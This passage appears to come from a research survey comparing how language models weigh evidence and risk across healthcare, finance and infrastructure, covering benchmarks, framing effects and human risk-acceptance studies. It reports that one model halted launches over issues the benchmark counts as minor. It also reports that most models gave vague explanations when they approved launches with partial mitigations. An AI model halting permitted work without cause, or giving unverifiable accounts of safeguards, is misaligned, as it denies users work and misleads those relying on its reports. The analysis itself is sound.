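A model could inspect more often in healthcare while using the same rule in every domain. SAFE always sets the loss from a failed launch at 150 points, but a model may think the points leave out harm to patients. If it counts a failed triage assistant as a loss of 400 points, the value of inspecting is 400p, and inspecting is worthwhile in 92% of cases across the three probabilities, compared with 75% to 83% for a loss of 150. The difference of 8 to 17 percentage points is about the size of the observed spread. The model would have a lower approval threshold in healthcare without requiring a higher standard of evidence.

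The name of the evidence may also affect how often models request it. In healthcare the model can request a "Clinical Validation Report", which sounds more like a required step than the "Performance Audit" available in financial fraud. In a separate experiment with 50 scenarios, Tafveez found that a duty to fix any problems could make models more willing to give up points for evidence. When inspecting required giving up 60 points, GPT-5.5's inspection rate rose from 33% without the duty to 47% with it, and Opus 4.8's rose from 72% to 92%, though the rates for o3 and Sonnet 4.6 changed little. Models could infer similar duties from a medical setting even when none are stated.

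Some of the issues also make more sense in healthcare. The severe issue is always bias against a protected demographic group, with an error rate 34% higher than normal for the people affected. That is a realistic worry for a triage assistant. It is a strange one for a cybersecurity system that installs software patches, or for one that screens molecules in drug discovery. A model that finds the warning implausible might reasonably pay less to check it. (Gain and loss wording can't explain the spread, because the payoffs have the same wording in every domain.)

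### What models did with the evidence

Opus 4.8 inspected most often but had the lowest halt rate after inspecting. It halted in 53% of the cases it inspected, compared with 74% for Sonnet 4.6 and 71% for o3. Tafveez concludes that seeking evidence and responding to it are separate traits, but much of the difference in halt rates comes from which cases each model inspected.

Opus inspected nearly everything, so only about 52% of the findings it saw were medium or high. It halted for all of those and almost nothing else. o3 mostly skipped the inspection when the likely issue was minor. Its published rates imply that roughly 70% to 85% of its findings were medium or high, and it halted for 88% of those. o3's higher halt rate therefore doesn't mean that it was more cautious than Opus about the same finding.

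Sonnet 4.6 was more cautious after inspecting. Only about 58% to 65% of its findings could have been medium or high, but it halted in 74% of cases, so it must have stopped some launches over issues that SAFE counts as minor.

SAFE recommends partial mitigation for low-severity findings, which engineers can patch after launch. Opus 4.8 chose it in 29% of all the cases it inspected, while Sonnet 4.6 chose it for only 42% of low-severity findings. An AI classifier then judged whether each explanation named a concrete measure that someone could check, such as limiting the launch to 5% of traffic and rolling it back automatically if errors exceed 2%. Explanations failed this test, because they were vague or didn't address the risk, in 94% of o3's partial mitigations, 91% of GPT-5.5's and 64% of Opus 4.8's, but only 20% of Sonnet 4.6's.

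These figures probably overstate the problem, because the prompt asked for three to five sentences explaining the decision, not for a mitigation plan. The classifier also agreed with one human reviewer on 81% of a sample of second-stage explanations and with another on only 68%. Still, a hospital advised to switch on its dosing pump "with mitigations" should ask what they are, for example whether staff will enter doses by hand for drugs that the limiter doesn't cover.

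SAFE reports results by domain only for inspections, so it doesn't show whether models accept a partial safeguard more readily in fraud detection than in healthcare.

### Clinical models that can decide, ask or defer

A study within one field can show what an inspection rate leaves out, though not how a model's standards change between fields. In *Decide, Ask, or Defer*, Yang and Wu (2026) gave three models the records of 50 synthetic patients, showing 25%, 50%, 75% or all of each record. In each of the 200 resulting cases, a model could make a diagnosis, ask for one more piece of information or hand the case to a clinician. The prompt didn't reveal how much of the record was missing.

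| Model | Decide | Ask | Defer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 18.5% | 65% | 16.5% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 65% | 33.5% | 1.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 53.5% | 21% | 25.5% |

At least two of the three models chose different actions in 137 of the 200 cases. Some of this disagreement may come from the settings, because the researchers switched off GPT's step-by-step reasoning but left the other two models' reasoning at its defaults.

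Qwen asked for more information in half of the cases in which it had already seen the whole record, so its requests didn't always reflect a gap in the evidence. It made a diagnosis 68% of the time after receiving an item it had chosen, compared with 57% after an item chosen at random, a difference on the edge of statistical significance. But its diagnoses were correct about two-thirds of the time in both conditions.

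The options available to the model had a much larger effect. When Qwen could only decide or abstain, it made a diagnosis in 68.5% of cases. When it could also ask for more information, it made a diagnosis immediately in 18.5% of cases and in 54% overall, including those decided after follow-up. Correct diagnoses fell from 52.5% to 39% of cases, while wrong ones barely changed, from 16% to 15%. A hospital that asks a model to either "approve" or "hold" its pump might therefore get an approval from a model that would have requested another test if it could.

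Medicine doesn't reliably make models cautious either. In *Quantifying and Mitigating Premature Closure in Frontier LLMs*, Handler, Bedi and Shah (2026) gave five leading models medical multiple-choice questions with the correct option removed. The models still picked a wrong answer on 55% to 81% of questions from one exam set and 53% to 82% from another. Prompts that emphasized safety made this less common but didn't eliminate it.

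### Financial advice based on one uncertain answer

Financial advisers have to estimate a client's risk tolerance, usually by asking about it, and the answers are unreliable. In a US survey of 3,712 people, 41% switched to another of the four possible answers when interviewers repeated the question two years later. *Same Person, Different Advice* (Bakshi, Bose and colleagues, 2026) used this survey to test seven models. It gave each model two descriptions of each of 800 real households, identical except for the client's answer, which came from 2007 in one and 2009 in the other.

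The share of savings that the models recommended putting in stocks moved by 10 to 16 percentage points on average, and by 24 to 35 points for clients whose answer had changed. Repeating an identical prompt moved it by only 0.6 to 4.2 points.

Advice should respond to a client's answer, but less strongly if the answer is unreliable. A standard statistical formula estimates the client's true attitude as

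m + λ(x − m),

where x is the client's answer and m is the answer that age, income and other known facts predict. The weight λ is

λ = (ρ − R²)/(1 − R²).

Here ρ is the reliability of the answer, which the researchers estimated at 0.47 from the correlation between the two interviews. R², the share of the variation in answers that the known facts explain, is 0.21. These values give a λ of 0.33. If the facts predict level 2 and the client picks level 3, the best estimate is therefore about 2.3.

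The models gave the answer much more weight than that. Five responded at least 96% as strongly as when the researchers told them the answer was very reliable. Claude Haiku 5.5 responded 89% as strongly and Claude Sonnet 5.5 responded 77% as strongly. If the models would treat a client's true attitude as they treated a "very reliable" answer, their advice moved 2.4 to 3.3 times as much as it should have.

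That ratio depends on how reliable the answers are. The two interviews took place before and after the worst of the 2008 financial crisis, so some clients may have changed their minds. At a reliability of 0.8, which is higher than the researchers have seen for any single question of this kind, six models would still overreact by 30% to 50%, while Sonnet 5.5 would show no clear excess.

Warning the models that the answer was unreliable steadied the advice of most of them, but it also raised the recommended share in stocks from 4% to 22% for clients who had said they would take no financial risk. Asking the client about a changed answer worked better. When the client picked a neighboring answer by mistake, advice given at once moved by 33.5 points on average, but only by 1.9 points if the adviser first asked about the change and the client corrected it. When the client confirmed a change, the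 models still adjusted their advice fully.

However, the researchers wrote both the question and the client's reply, so no model chose to ask. The main test didn't allow questions, because the models had to reply with a single number. It therefore measured how much weight they gave to weak evidence, not how much evidence they would seek. Similarly, if the trading firm in the running example tells a model that its check catches 85% of oversized positions, the model may treat the figure as exact, even if it comes from a handful of tests.

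### The closest infrastructure study

No infrastructure study seems to fix the payoffs and put a price on evidence as SAFE does. The closest, *Not Until the Evidence Says So* (Bi, Wang and Ma, 2026), has models investigate failures after they happen, using files from aviation, rail, maritime and chemical accidents, vehicle defects and server failures. A model requests evidence over up to 15 turns, then either closes the case by stating the cause or leaves it open and names what is missing. For the accident and defect cases, the official report determines which decision is correct.

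Gemini 3.8 Flash identified the right cause in 84% of the 64 main test cases. It also closed 17 of the 41 cases that official investigators had left undetermined. In another test, the researchers removed the evidence supporting the known cause of each case. Gemini still closed 93% of these cases, compared with 100% when they removed the same number of less important items. Its decisions to close cases therefore depended very little on whether it had the key evidence.

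Bi and colleagues also tested models on new kinds of cases. Gemini closed 8 of 12 medical cases and 6 of 17 cases from a simulated chemical plant that should have stayed open. That would make it quicker to close cases in medicine, the opposite of the pattern in SAFE. But with so few cases, a gap this large could easily be due to chance (p ≈ 0.14), and the medical and industrial files contain very different evidence.

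The study also suggests how a model could learn to use the domain as a shortcut. Most of the aviation and vehicle-defect cases in the data had no established cause, while most cases from the transport and chemical-safety boards did. A rule that used only the source of a case, and none of its evidence, scored 83% when the researchers weighted the two kinds of case equally, slightly better than Gemini's 79%. A model trained on such data could learn to require more evidence in aviation than in rail just because aviation cases more often stay open. The source indicates how often investigators find a cause, but not whether the evidence in a particular case is sufficient.

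Training can improve this. After the researchers trained a small open model on careful investigations, its rate of closing cases was 26 percentage points lower when key evidence was missing than when less important evidence was missing. Before training, the difference was 6 points. The training examples had to include cases left open, because a version trained without them never left a case open.

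Power grid operators may not want to rely on the model's judgment at all. In *TwinGridShield* (2026), an independent check screens the actions an AI agent proposes for a grid, because a correctly written command can still overload a line or cut off part of the network. The dam operator could use a similar check however much evidence the model requires before acting, but the check would not reveal how much that is.

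### Why the rates can't be compared across fields

The conditions in these studies differ too much to show which field makes models most careful. For example, GPT-5.5 inspected 68% of the time in SAFE, while GPT-5.6 Terra asked for more information in 21% of clinical cases, but this gap doesn't establish that models are less careful in medicine.

| Study | Cost of more evidence | Stated loss from a mistake | Is the right amount of evidence known? |
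|---|---|---|---|
| Tafveez | 0 to 60 points, or a mandatory review | 150 points | Yes, given assumptions about which issues cause failures |
| Yang and Wu | None, but only one question | None | No, only the correct diagnosis |
| Bakshi and colleagues | Models couldn't choose to ask | None | No |
| Bi and colleagues | None, within 15 turns | None | Partly, from the official finding |

Deducting points for evidence can, by itself, sharply change how often a model seeks it. In the 50-scenario experiment, all four SAFE models inspected every time when the evidence was free and brought no obligations. When inspecting meant losing 60 points, o3 inspected only 18% of the time. The clinical models didn't have to give up points for an answer, but they could pass the case to a clinician, an option that SAFE doesn't offer. They also weren't told how bad a wrong diagnosis would be, so even a perfectly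 consistent model would have had to guess its approval threshold.

A fair comparison between domains would need matched cases. *AgentAbstain* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested AI agents on 263 pairs of tasks, where the tasks in each pair differ by one small change that makes it wrong to go ahead. An agent gets credit only if it acts in one version and holds back in the other, so always acting or always refusing scores zero. The best of 17 models handled 59.5% of the pairs correctly. Researchers could adapt this design by writing cases about a dosing pump and a set of dam gates with the same test results, the same price for further tests and the same losses. Each system would have one version with enough evidence and one without. A model that applied the same standard of evidence to both systems would approve, hold or ask for more tests at the same points.

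## Whether differences between domains are only effects of wording

Differences in wording can lead a model to give a hospital and a trading firm different advice, even if its risk tolerance is the same in medicine and finance. Suppose the hospital writes that its dose limiter misses 15% of overdoses, while the trading firm writes that its check catches 85% of oversized positions. The two safeguards have the same failure rate, but a model might react to the word "misses." Sceptics argue that many apparent differences between domains come from such wording, the order of the options or the format of the answer.

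Wording can shift models' choices by more than the 10 to 16 point spread between fields in the SAFE benchmark. In *Framing Effects in Independent-Agent Large Language Models*, Wang and Zhang (2026) gave 82 models a vote in which everyone who chooses A survives, while those who choose B survive only if enough other people choose B too. Models chose B in 4.3% of trials when the prompt opened with the guarantee that A is safe, and in 68.8% when it instead said that everyone survives if most people choose B. The comparison used a single pair of prompts, and the second only implies that A is always safe, so the models may not have noticed that the rules were the same.

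### Response habits that look like risk attitudes

A model may tend to pick high numbers, or the option labeled B, whatever the question. In *Apparent Psychological Profiles of Large Language Models are Largely a Measurement Artifact*, Meyer, Garcia and Wulff (2026) argue that such habits explain most of the differences between models on psychological tests. They gave 56 models 29 tests of personality and risk-taking, and compared the results with those of large human samples.

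Their method relies on questions that point in opposite directions. An anxious person agrees with "I worry about things" and disagrees with "I keep my cool," but a respondent who tends to agree with everything agrees with both. Gambling tasks can do the same by making the risky option A in some questions and B in others. The researchers describe an answer x as

x = m + k(θ − m) + b + ε,

where m is the midpoint of the scale, θ is the trait, b is the response habit and ε is noise. The value of k is 1 for ordinary questions and −1 for reversed ones. A respondent's average answer is therefore θ + b on ordinary questions and 2m − θ + b on reversed ones. If respondents differ mainly in the trait, these two averages move in opposite directions. If they differ mainly in habit, the averages move together. With ρ as the correlation between the averages, the share of the variation that comes from habit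 is

(1 + ρ)/2.

On a standard personality questionnaire, ρ was between −0.69 and −0.82 for people and between +0.61 and +0.81 for models. Habit therefore explained 9% to 16% of the differences between people but 81% to 90% of the differences between models.

Those percentages are for personality tests, and response habits seem to affect risk tests more. On the researchers' index of these habits, where the average person scores 0.09, models averaged 0.30 on personality tests and 0.51 on risk tests. Proprietary models had weaker habits than open ones, but still stronger than people's. When nearly all of a test's questions were scored in the same direction, the test looked very reliable for models, with a Cronbach's alpha (a standard measure of how well a test's questions agree) of 0.85 to 0.96. When the two directions were evenly balanced, alpha fell to about zero.

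On DOSPERT, a questionnaire about risk-taking in different parts of life, a high number always means boldness, so a model that tends to choose high numbers will look bold in every area. This weakens any ranking of models based on DOSPERT. But the same tendency can't explain why all 12 models in Zeng and colleagues' study were more willing to take social risks than health risks, because it would raise both scores.

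A response habit creates a false difference between domains only if the prompts differ in format or the habit is stronger in one domain. Suppose a model picks the second option 60% of the time, regardless of the system it is judging. If "approve" comes second in the medical prompt and first in the financial one, the model approves 60% of medical systems and 40% of financial ones. If the order is the same in both prompts, it approves systems in both domains at the same rate.

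### The same odds as a gain or a loss

Zhang, Cui and colleagues (2026) tested wording in more realistic requests for advice in *Same Probabilities, Different Advice*. Their benchmark, FrameBench-HPS, has 240 scenarios, 60 each in healthcare, finance, education and careers, and legal and consumer rights. In one, a user is considering investing $8,000 of their $20,000 savings in a friend's startup. One version gives a 60% chance that this will lead to a positive financial outcome, and another gives a 40% chance that it will not. Each scenario came with four probabilities of success, from 20% to 80%, and seven models had to answer "yes," "no" or "uncertain."

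Changing the wording changed the recommendation in 32.4% of 6,644 comparisons. The rate ranged from 22% for Qwen3-VL-235B to 63% for GPT-4o-mini, with GPT-5 at 33%. But models switched directly between "yes" and "no" in only 0.6% of comparisons. In 92% of the changes, the recommendation moved one step toward caution under the loss wording (1,301 from "uncertain" to "no" and 681 from "yes" to "uncertain"). A study that allowed only "yes" or "no" might have found far fewer changes.

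Random variation doesn't explain the effect of gain and loss wording. In a follow-up with three of the models and 32 scenarios, repeats of the same prompt disagreed 7.1% of the time, while gain and loss versions disagreed 34.3% of the time. Telling the models to ignore the phrasing reduced disagreement between the two versions from 34.2% to 22.8%. Stating both probabilities, such as a 60% chance of a positive outcome and a 40% chance of no positive outcome, reduced it to 6.7%. This last result was almost guaranteed, because the gain and loss prompts then contain the same sentence. It shows that a company can remove the problem by standardizing its prompts, but it doesn't show that the models have become less sensitive to wording.

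Zhang and colleagues report these results by model and by probability but not by domain, so the results don't show whether wording matters more in healthcare than in finance. The benchmark also doesn't compare how cautious the models are in each field, because the scenarios describe different decisions. The prompts rarely specify how bad a failure would be, so a model has to guess, and the loss wording may lead it to assume a worse failure.

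### Why some studies find little effect

Giving models more information reduces framing effects, but not reliably. *Information Access and Gain-Loss Framing in Six Large Language Models* (Chandramouli and Gernand, 2026) used four scenarios in which a safe option saves a third of what is at stake and a risky one saves all or nothing. For example, one program saves 200 of 600 people for certain, while another has a one-in-three chance of saving all of them. Before choosing, models could read up to four of seven cards on topics such as the options' costs, reliability and worst cases. The table shows how far each model's rate of choosing the safe option fell, in percentage points, when the prompt described losses instead of gains.

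| Model | No cards | Up to 2 cards | Up to 4 cards |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 62 | 11 | 4 |
| GPT-4o | 41 | 15 | 6 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 27 | 17 | 7 |
| Qwen3 235B | 69 | 2 | 10 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 79 | 44 | 32 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 60 | 36 | 66 |

Even these reductions may overstate how much the cards help. Most of the cards gave reasons against the gamble, which would push models toward the safe option under either wording. Paraphrasing a scenario also changed the gap measured without cards by 7 to 50 points, depending on the model, even though the numbers and the gain or loss wording stayed the same.

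For GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o, almost all of the gap that remained with cards came from the disease outbreak. Without it, their gaps were at most 3 points. This is weak evidence that the models treat health differently, because the outbreak closely resembles a famous psychology experiment that was probably in their training data. The loss version also explicitly includes the 400 deaths, while the gain version includes only the 200 people saved.

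All six of those models answered without reasoning first. Ge and colleagues found that gain and loss wording had almost no effect on reasoning models, yet Gemini 2.5 Pro, one of their stable models, changed its recommendation in 32.6% of comparisons in FrameBench-HPS. The two tests involve different tasks. Ge and colleagues offered gambles such as an 80% chance of 5,000 against a certain 3,500, then turned the gains into losses of the same size. This changes the gamble itself, including which option has the better average. The gamble is better for gains (4,000 against 3,500), and the sure amount is better for losses. A model that calculates the averages passes the test. FrameBench-HPS has no payoffs to calculate with, and a model can answer "uncertain."

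The results in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (Smolin and Wilder, 2026) are harder for sceptics to explain. The researchers asked several models 16 questions about each of 500 cases in three very different domains: screening patients for kidney disease, finding the hidden enemy in the party game Werewolf, and predicting the results of social science experiments. The models had to give a probability for some questions and a decision for others. For the most capable models, a single number, interpreted as the model's degree of belief, predicted most of the answers well.

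The prompts presented decisions in three equivalent forms: a probability above which to act, a statement of how much worse a missed case is than a false alarm, or a bet. Under the rule from medicine's threshold model, a missed case 19 times as bad as a false alarm gives a threshold of 5%. Weaker models had different thresholds for different forms, and often acted on a bet only at a higher probability. These differences had largely disappeared in GPT-5.6 Terra, the strongest of the three models whose thresholds the paper plots.

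Smolin and Wilder also checked whether they could predict decisions in a domain they hadn't used to fit their formula:

ln[P(act) / P(not act)] = α + β[logit(z) − logit(τ)].

Here z is the model's inferred belief, τ is the threshold that the prompt implies, and logit(z) means ln[z/(1 − z)]. The values of α and β are the same in every domain. If a model were much more reluctant to act in one domain, a single α would not fit every domain. For the most capable models, the formula explained about 60% to 80% of the variation in decisions in the new domain. This is evidence against large effects of either wording or domain, but smaller effects are possible. The prompts supplied the threshold, which was never below 5%, so the study doesn't show what standard a model would choose for a system that may fail once in 1,000 uses.

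A model may also produce a framing effect because it recognizes the experiment. Bose (2026), in *Recognition, Simulation, and Refusal*, tested OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120B on the disease outbreak problem. When the prompt didn't mention an experiment, the model chose the safe option only 2 percentage points more often under gain wording than under loss wording. When the prompt named the experiment, the gap was 62 points. Naming the experiment also raised the gap from 2 to 79 points for an invented logistics problem with the same structure, so the model wasn't just repeating the textbook answer. The study used only one scenario of each kind.

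Framing effects are therefore less likely to appear when a prompt states the payoffs, when the model reasons step by step, and when there is no "uncertain" option. A request to approve a real system usually doesn't state payoffs, so even a reasoning model may still be influenced by the phrasing. The newer models Mikaelson and colleagues tested mostly ignored the scenario, but this doesn't settle the matter either, because the prompts gave exact odds and outcomes.

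### Unequal noise between domains

Using the same style of wording in every domain doesn't fully solve the problem if some domains are more sensitive to wording than others. *Framing Matters* (Hwang, Kim and colleagues, 2026) measured how often three small open models changed their decisions after a plain paraphrase. Paraphrasing whole scenarios changed 26% to 34% of the models' medical triage decisions but only 12% to 14% of their decisions about moral dilemmas. The pattern was less regular when only the options were paraphrased. In one set of those tests, Mistral 7B changed about 13% of its decisions in each domain.

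The medical cases may have been closer calls. Even so, a difference in noise between domains can look like a difference in caution, because random changes push approval rates toward 50%. Suppose a model would approve 90% of systems in each of two domains if wording had no effect. If rewording randomly reverses 30% of its decisions in one domain, it approves 0.9 × 0.7 + 0.1 × 0.3 = 66% of systems there. If rewording randomly reverses 13% in the other, it approves about 80%. The model then seems 14 points more cautious in the first domain, a gap about as large as the spread in SAFE.

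Rewriting a scenario to emphasize certain values, such as protecting people or free expression, changed 36% to 47% of decisions on average, compared with 18% to 22% for plain paraphrases. Medical prompts often mention protecting patients, so a model's caution about them could come from that emphasis rather than from the medical setting. However, some of the rewrites also seem to alter the facts. In one, a post with "harmful ideology" becomes "a contested idea raising an open debate."

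### The closest existing experiment

No published study seems to change only the domain label in a decision to approve or hold a system with a partial safeguard. The closest, *An analysis of AI Decision under Risk* (Payne, 2025), gave five models civilian and military scenarios with the same odds. Each scenario offered a choice between a sure gain of 0.5, a 50% chance of 1 and a 25% chance of 2, or the equivalent choice about preventing losses. The three options had the same expected value. Payne scored them 0, 1 and 2 from safest to riskiest, then subtracted the average score under gain wording from the average under loss wording. The table gives the mean of the five models' published scores.

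| Scenario | Type | Extra risk-taking under loss wording |
|---|---|---|
| Championship game | Civilian | +1.67 |
| Business merger | Civilian | −0.03 |
| Career change | Civilian | −0.51 |
| Border dispute | Military | +0.43 |
| Maritime crisis | Military | +0.32 |
| Trade route | Military | −0.04 |

These scores don't support Payne's conclusion that military scenarios produce far larger framing effects than civilian ones. The largest effect is in a civilian scenario, and the differences within each type are bigger than the difference between the two averages. A French version of the border dispute had an effect of +0.19, less than half the effect in English, which suggests that language alone can matter as much as the subject.

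The championship result also reflects more than wording. In the gain version the game is tied, but in the loss version the team is 15 points behind with two minutes left. A coach that far behind should gamble, since losing by slightly less is worth nothing. When Payne removed the stories and gave GPT-4o and OpenAI's o3 only the mathematics, the framing effect disappeared. So the stories matter, but they differ in too many ways for the experiment to show which part is responsible.

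### How to test the label alone

A better experiment would give every decision the same structure and change only the few words that name the field. Each prompt would include both the number of failures the safeguard catches and the number it misses, and would let the model approve, hold or request more tests.

In one of the criminal cases in *When Names Change Verdicts* (2026), only the defendant's name changes, from James Smith to Jamal Washington. A test of domain labels needs to work the same way, changing the label but not the evidence. The paper's investment example is a less suitable model because it changes the source of a recommendation from a top-rated JP Morgan analyst to a retail investor's blog. That changes the quality of the evidence, so a different answer could be reasonable.

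The experiment would also need:

- **Several paraphrases.** Researchers should use every paraphrase in every domain and vary the order of the options. Otherwise a quirk of one sentence could pass for an effect of medicine, as it could with SAFE's single memo per domain.
- **An invented domain.** A made-up field with no familiar associations shows what the template does by itself. It isn't perfectly neutral, though. In another of Bose's experiments, an irrelevant number in the prompt had no effect on gpt-oss-120B's typical estimates of familiar quantities, but the model adopted it almost completely for invented ones. It may rely more heavily on a prompt's numbers when it has no knowledge of its own.
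- **Different levels of risk.** If the safeguard is obviously good, a model will approve it everywhere and any difference will stay hidden. Varying the catch rate on both sides of 80%, the break-even point in the running example, would reveal where the model switches in each domain.
- **Repeated runs.** Asking the same question several times shows how much of a difference is random.
- **Results for each scenario.** An average can hide changes in opposite directions.

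*How Retrieved Past Cases Influence LLM Approval Decisions* (2026) gave models three past cases with each new request and changed only the recorded outcomes, from "deny" to "approve." This raised DeepSeek V4.1 Flash's approval rate by 39 percentage points. The researchers detected no average effect for Claude Opus 5.5, but in one version of the test, "approve" labels raised its approval rate for 11 requests and lowered it for 20. Some of those changes are probably noise. Still, an average effect near zero doesn't show that a model ignored the labels.

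If a gap between domains remained after all these controls, the wording of the template couldn't explain it. The model might still infer something from the domain label, such as a greater loss in medicine than the prompt specifies. Asking it to estimate the failure rate and the loss as well as make a decision would help show whether it had done this.

### How many answers the test needs

Suppose a model approves 60% of systems in one domain and 70% in another. To have an 80% chance of detecting this difference at the usual 5% significance level, researchers need about

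n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

answers in each domain, where p₁ and p₂ are the two approval rates. This gives 7.84 × 0.45 / 0.01 = 353, and a slightly different version of the formula gives 356, so about 355 is a reasonable target. Comparing all four domains with one another involves six comparisons. A standard correction for the extra chances of a false alarm raises the number to about 545.

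The 355 answers needed per domain must be independent, and repeated answers to the same prompt are not independent. If r is the correlation between repeated answers to the same scenario, m repeats are equivalent to only m/[1 + (m − 1)r] independent answers. In the FrameBench-HPS follow-up, repeats disagreed about 7% of the time. For a model that approves 65% of systems overall, this implies a correlation of about 0.84, so ten repeats are equivalent to only about 1.2 independent answers. With ten repeats per scenario, the researchers would still need about 304 scenarios per domain, or 3,040 answers instead of 355.

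Using the same scenarios in every domain reduces the number needed much more. Each scenario is then compared with itself under a different label, and only scenarios where the answer changes affect the test. If changing the label turns "hold" into "approve" in 15% of scenarios and "approve" into "hold" in 5%, the approval rate still rises by 10 points, but about 155 matched scenarios are enough to detect it. SAFE's main results and FrameBench-HPS each have 60 scenarios per domain. With 60 matched scenarios and the same 20% of answers changing, the test could reliably detect only gaps of about 16 points or more.

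## Whether familiarity and social acceptance lower the bar

A model might approve the dosing pump but hold back the AI agent, even if the two prompts match in wording and numbers, because hospitals have used pumps for decades and AI agents are new. People are often said to accept familiar dangers more readily than new ones that are no worse, though the evidence for this is weaker than commonly assumed. Language models may have learned the same tendency from human writing, but there is very little direct evidence on whether they have.

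### Risks people choose and risks they don't

In 1969 the engineer Chauncey Starr tried to infer from accident statistics how much risk Americans were willing to accept. He estimated the death rate and the benefit for several activities, and separated the activities people choose from the ones they can't easily avoid. He suggested that the public accepts voluntary risks about 1,000 times as great as involuntary ones, and that the acceptable risk rises with roughly the third power of the benefit, so twice the benefit makes eight times the risk acceptable.

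Under Starr's ratio, if patients who agreed to use the pump accepted a failure rate of 0.1%, people living below the dam, who never agreed to the risk, would accept only 0.0001%. Showing that the gate software meets that limit would take about 3 million trials without a failure.

Otway and Cohen (1975), in *Revealed Preferences*, reanalyzed Starr's data and found little support for either of his rules. In the best fits, risk rose with about the 1.8 power of benefit for voluntary activities and the 6th power for involuntary ones. The two curves cross, so no single ratio separates them. The involuntary curve had only four points. One, natural hazards, had no estimated benefit, so its position was arbitrary. Another depended on valuing electricity at about $1,000 per person, but a different method gives about $100.

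Starr had also used data on miners, whose accident rates rose with roughly the third power of their wages. Otway and Cohen subtracted $2 an hour as the basic pay for mining without the danger, and the relationship between risk and the remaining pay became roughly linear. The rule B/(B + L) also predicts that twice the benefit justifies about twice the risk when the loss is much larger than the benefit. Accident statistics also can't show what people believed about the risks they took.

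### What people call acceptable

In 1978 the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff and his colleagues asked 76 members of the Oregon League of Women Voters and their husbands to judge 30 activities and technologies, from bicycles to nuclear power. Some participants rated the risks and others the benefits. Everyone then said how many times safer each activity would have to be to be acceptable, or how many times riskier it could be and still be acceptable, and rated it on nine characteristics. Two factors summarized most of these characteristics. "Dread" covered risks that are catastrophic, fatal and instinctively frightening, while "unknown risk" covered those that are new, delayed, involuntary or poorly understood.

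Fox-Glassman and Weber (2016), in *What makes risk acceptable?*, repeated the study with 75 Americans recruited online in 2013. Participants ranked the risks in nearly the same order as in 1978 (a rank correlation of 0.83), and the same two factors explained the pattern. Their views on which risks were acceptable had changed more. About half of the judgments in 1978 were that an activity should be safer, compared with 26% in 2013. The earlier participants had also wanted larger safety improvements for riskier activities and accepted somewhat more risk from beneficial ones, but neither correlation was significant in the new sample.

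| Technology or activity | Perceived risk | Perceived age (1 = new, 7 = old) | Times safer it should be (risk raters / benefit raters) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handguns | 77 | 5.7 | 1.1 / 1.0 |
| Nuclear power | 64 | 3.7 | 2.5 / 2.7 |
| Smoking | 56 | 5.8 | 1.0 / 1.3 |
| Motor vehicles | 50 | 5.7 | 7.9 / 4.7 |
| Vaccinations | 20 | 4.3 | 1.6 / 1.9 |
| X-rays | 20 | 4.9 | 0.8 / 1.1 |

If familiarity lowered the bar, people would ask for smaller improvements from technologies that seemed older. The rank correlation between perceived age and the improvement people wanted, calculated from the published averages for all 30 items, is −0.06 for participants who rated risks and −0.21 for those who rated benefits. Both have the expected sign, but neither is distinguishable from zero. The correlation with dread is also weak, below 0.2 in both groups. People wanted even cars, one of the most familiar technologies,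 to be five to eight times safer.

This is not a strong test, because every item came from the 1978 list, so none was new by 2013. Averages can also hide disagreement. Handguns seem to need no improvement on average, but the result would be the same if one person wanted them ten times safer and another would tolerate ten times the risk.

Familiarity may affect how risky something seems more than how much risk people will accept. Fox-Glassman and Weber describe a formula from Weber's earlier research:

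willingness to take a risk = perceived benefit − b × perceived risk,

where b is the person's risk attitude. In this account, familiarity changes the perceived risk and benefit and can leave b alone. A meta-analysis cited by Brauner, Glawe and colleagues (2024), in *Mapping Public Perception of Artificial Intelligence*, fits this view, since it found that familiarity and trust reduce the risk people see in AI built for specific tasks.

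### Liking a technology

*A psychological study of the inverse relationship* (Alhakami and Slovic, 1994) found that people who judge a technology to be risky also tend to judge it less beneficial, and linked this pattern to people's overall opinion of the technology. Many technologies are both risky and useful, so there is no reason to expect the pattern in reality. *The Affect Heuristic in Judgments of Risks and Benefits* (Finucane, Alhakami and colleagues) proposed that people base both judgments on their feelings about the technology. The inverse relationship was stronger when participants had to answer quickly. A replication, *Risky Therefore Not Beneficial* (2022), found that judgments of risk were easier to shift than judgments of benefit.

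Fischhoff's study and its 2013 repeat found no such link, but both used different people to rate risks and benefits, then compared the averages. *The taxonomy of risky activities and technologies* (Sokołowska-Pohorille and Rey, 2025) had the same 382 people rate both for 24 activities, and found a very strong inverse relationship between the two in the individual answers.

This entanglement would distort an approval decision twice. Suppose a decision-maker who dislikes the dam's gate software halves its estimated benefit and doubles its estimated failure rate. Halving the benefit lowers the highest acceptable failure rate from 0.1% to 0.05%. Because the failure estimate is doubled, the software meets that limit only if an unbiased estimate would be below 0.025%, a quarter of the proper limit.

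### When familiarity is evidence

It can be perfectly reasonable to favor an old system, because it usually has a longer track record. Suppose that before seeing any results, a decision-maker considers every failure rate from 0% to 100% equally likely. This is called a uniform prior. After n uses with k failures, the estimated failure rate is

(k + 1)/(n + 2).

The table applies this to the running example, where a success is worth 1 unit, a failure costs 999 and the threshold is 0.1%.

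| Track record | Estimated failure rate | Expected value of approving, per use |
|---|---|---|
| 100 uses, no failures | 0.98% | −8.8 units |
| 998 uses, no failures | 0.1% | 0 |
| 10,000 uses, no failures | 0.01% | +0.9 units |
| 10,000 uses, 20 failures | 0.21% | −1.1 units |

A model that approves a system with 10,000 clean uses and holds one with 100 is therefore deciding correctly and isn't biased toward the familiar. If a hospital could run the newer system under supervision, about 900 more clean uses would bring it to the break-even point. Reaching 95% confidence under the rule of three would take about 3,000 clean uses in total.

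The uniform prior is pessimistic for a professionally engineered pump, since it gives a 90% failure rate as much initial weight as a 0.01% one. If engineers' knowledge of similar pumps is equivalent to 998 failure-free uses, the newer pump's 100 uses lower its estimated failure rate to 1/1,100, or 0.09%. Approving both pumps is then reasonable. A study that includes only the two pumps' records, without this background knowledge, can't establish which answer is right.

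Familiarity works as comfort when it changes the decision without adding evidence. One sign would be a model approving an old type of pump but holding back approval of a new type when both have had 10,000 uses without a failure in the same conditions. Another would be a model approving the old pump despite 20 failures in 10,000 uses. This comfort can also sustain itself, because a new system never builds a record if nobody approves it.

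### What social acceptance can stand for

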